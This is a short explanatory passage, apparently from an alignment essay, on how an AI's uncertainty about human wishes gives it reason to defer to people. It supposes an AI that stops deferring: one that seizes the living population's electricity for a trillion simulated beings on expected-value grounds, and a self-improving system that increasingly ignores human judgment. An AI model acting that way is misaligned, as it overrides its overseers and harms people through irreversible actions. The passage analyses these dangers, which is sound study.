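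Uncertainty protects people when the system considers their real wishes a serious possibility and can learn something from their decisions that it can't easily learn another way. For example, a system unsure whether uploading someone counts as killing them would have a strong reason to ask first, because destroying a brain is irreversible, but it would have no reason to ask if it were sure that uploading didn't count as killing.

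An AI that is uncertain about who matters could be dangerous if it doesn't defer to humans at all. Suppose it assigned a 1% chance to simulated people mattering as much as living ones, and could run a trillion of them. If it multiplied the two numbers, the simulations would count for as much as 10 billion people, more than are now alive. It might then take the living population's electricity for the sake of beings that, by its own estimate, probably didn't matter.

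Self-improvement would also tend to weaken the protection. As a system learned more, it would have less doubt about its plans. People would find those plans harder to judge, so they would make more mistakes. Both changes would give the system more reason to ignore people, even if it is wrong about what they want.
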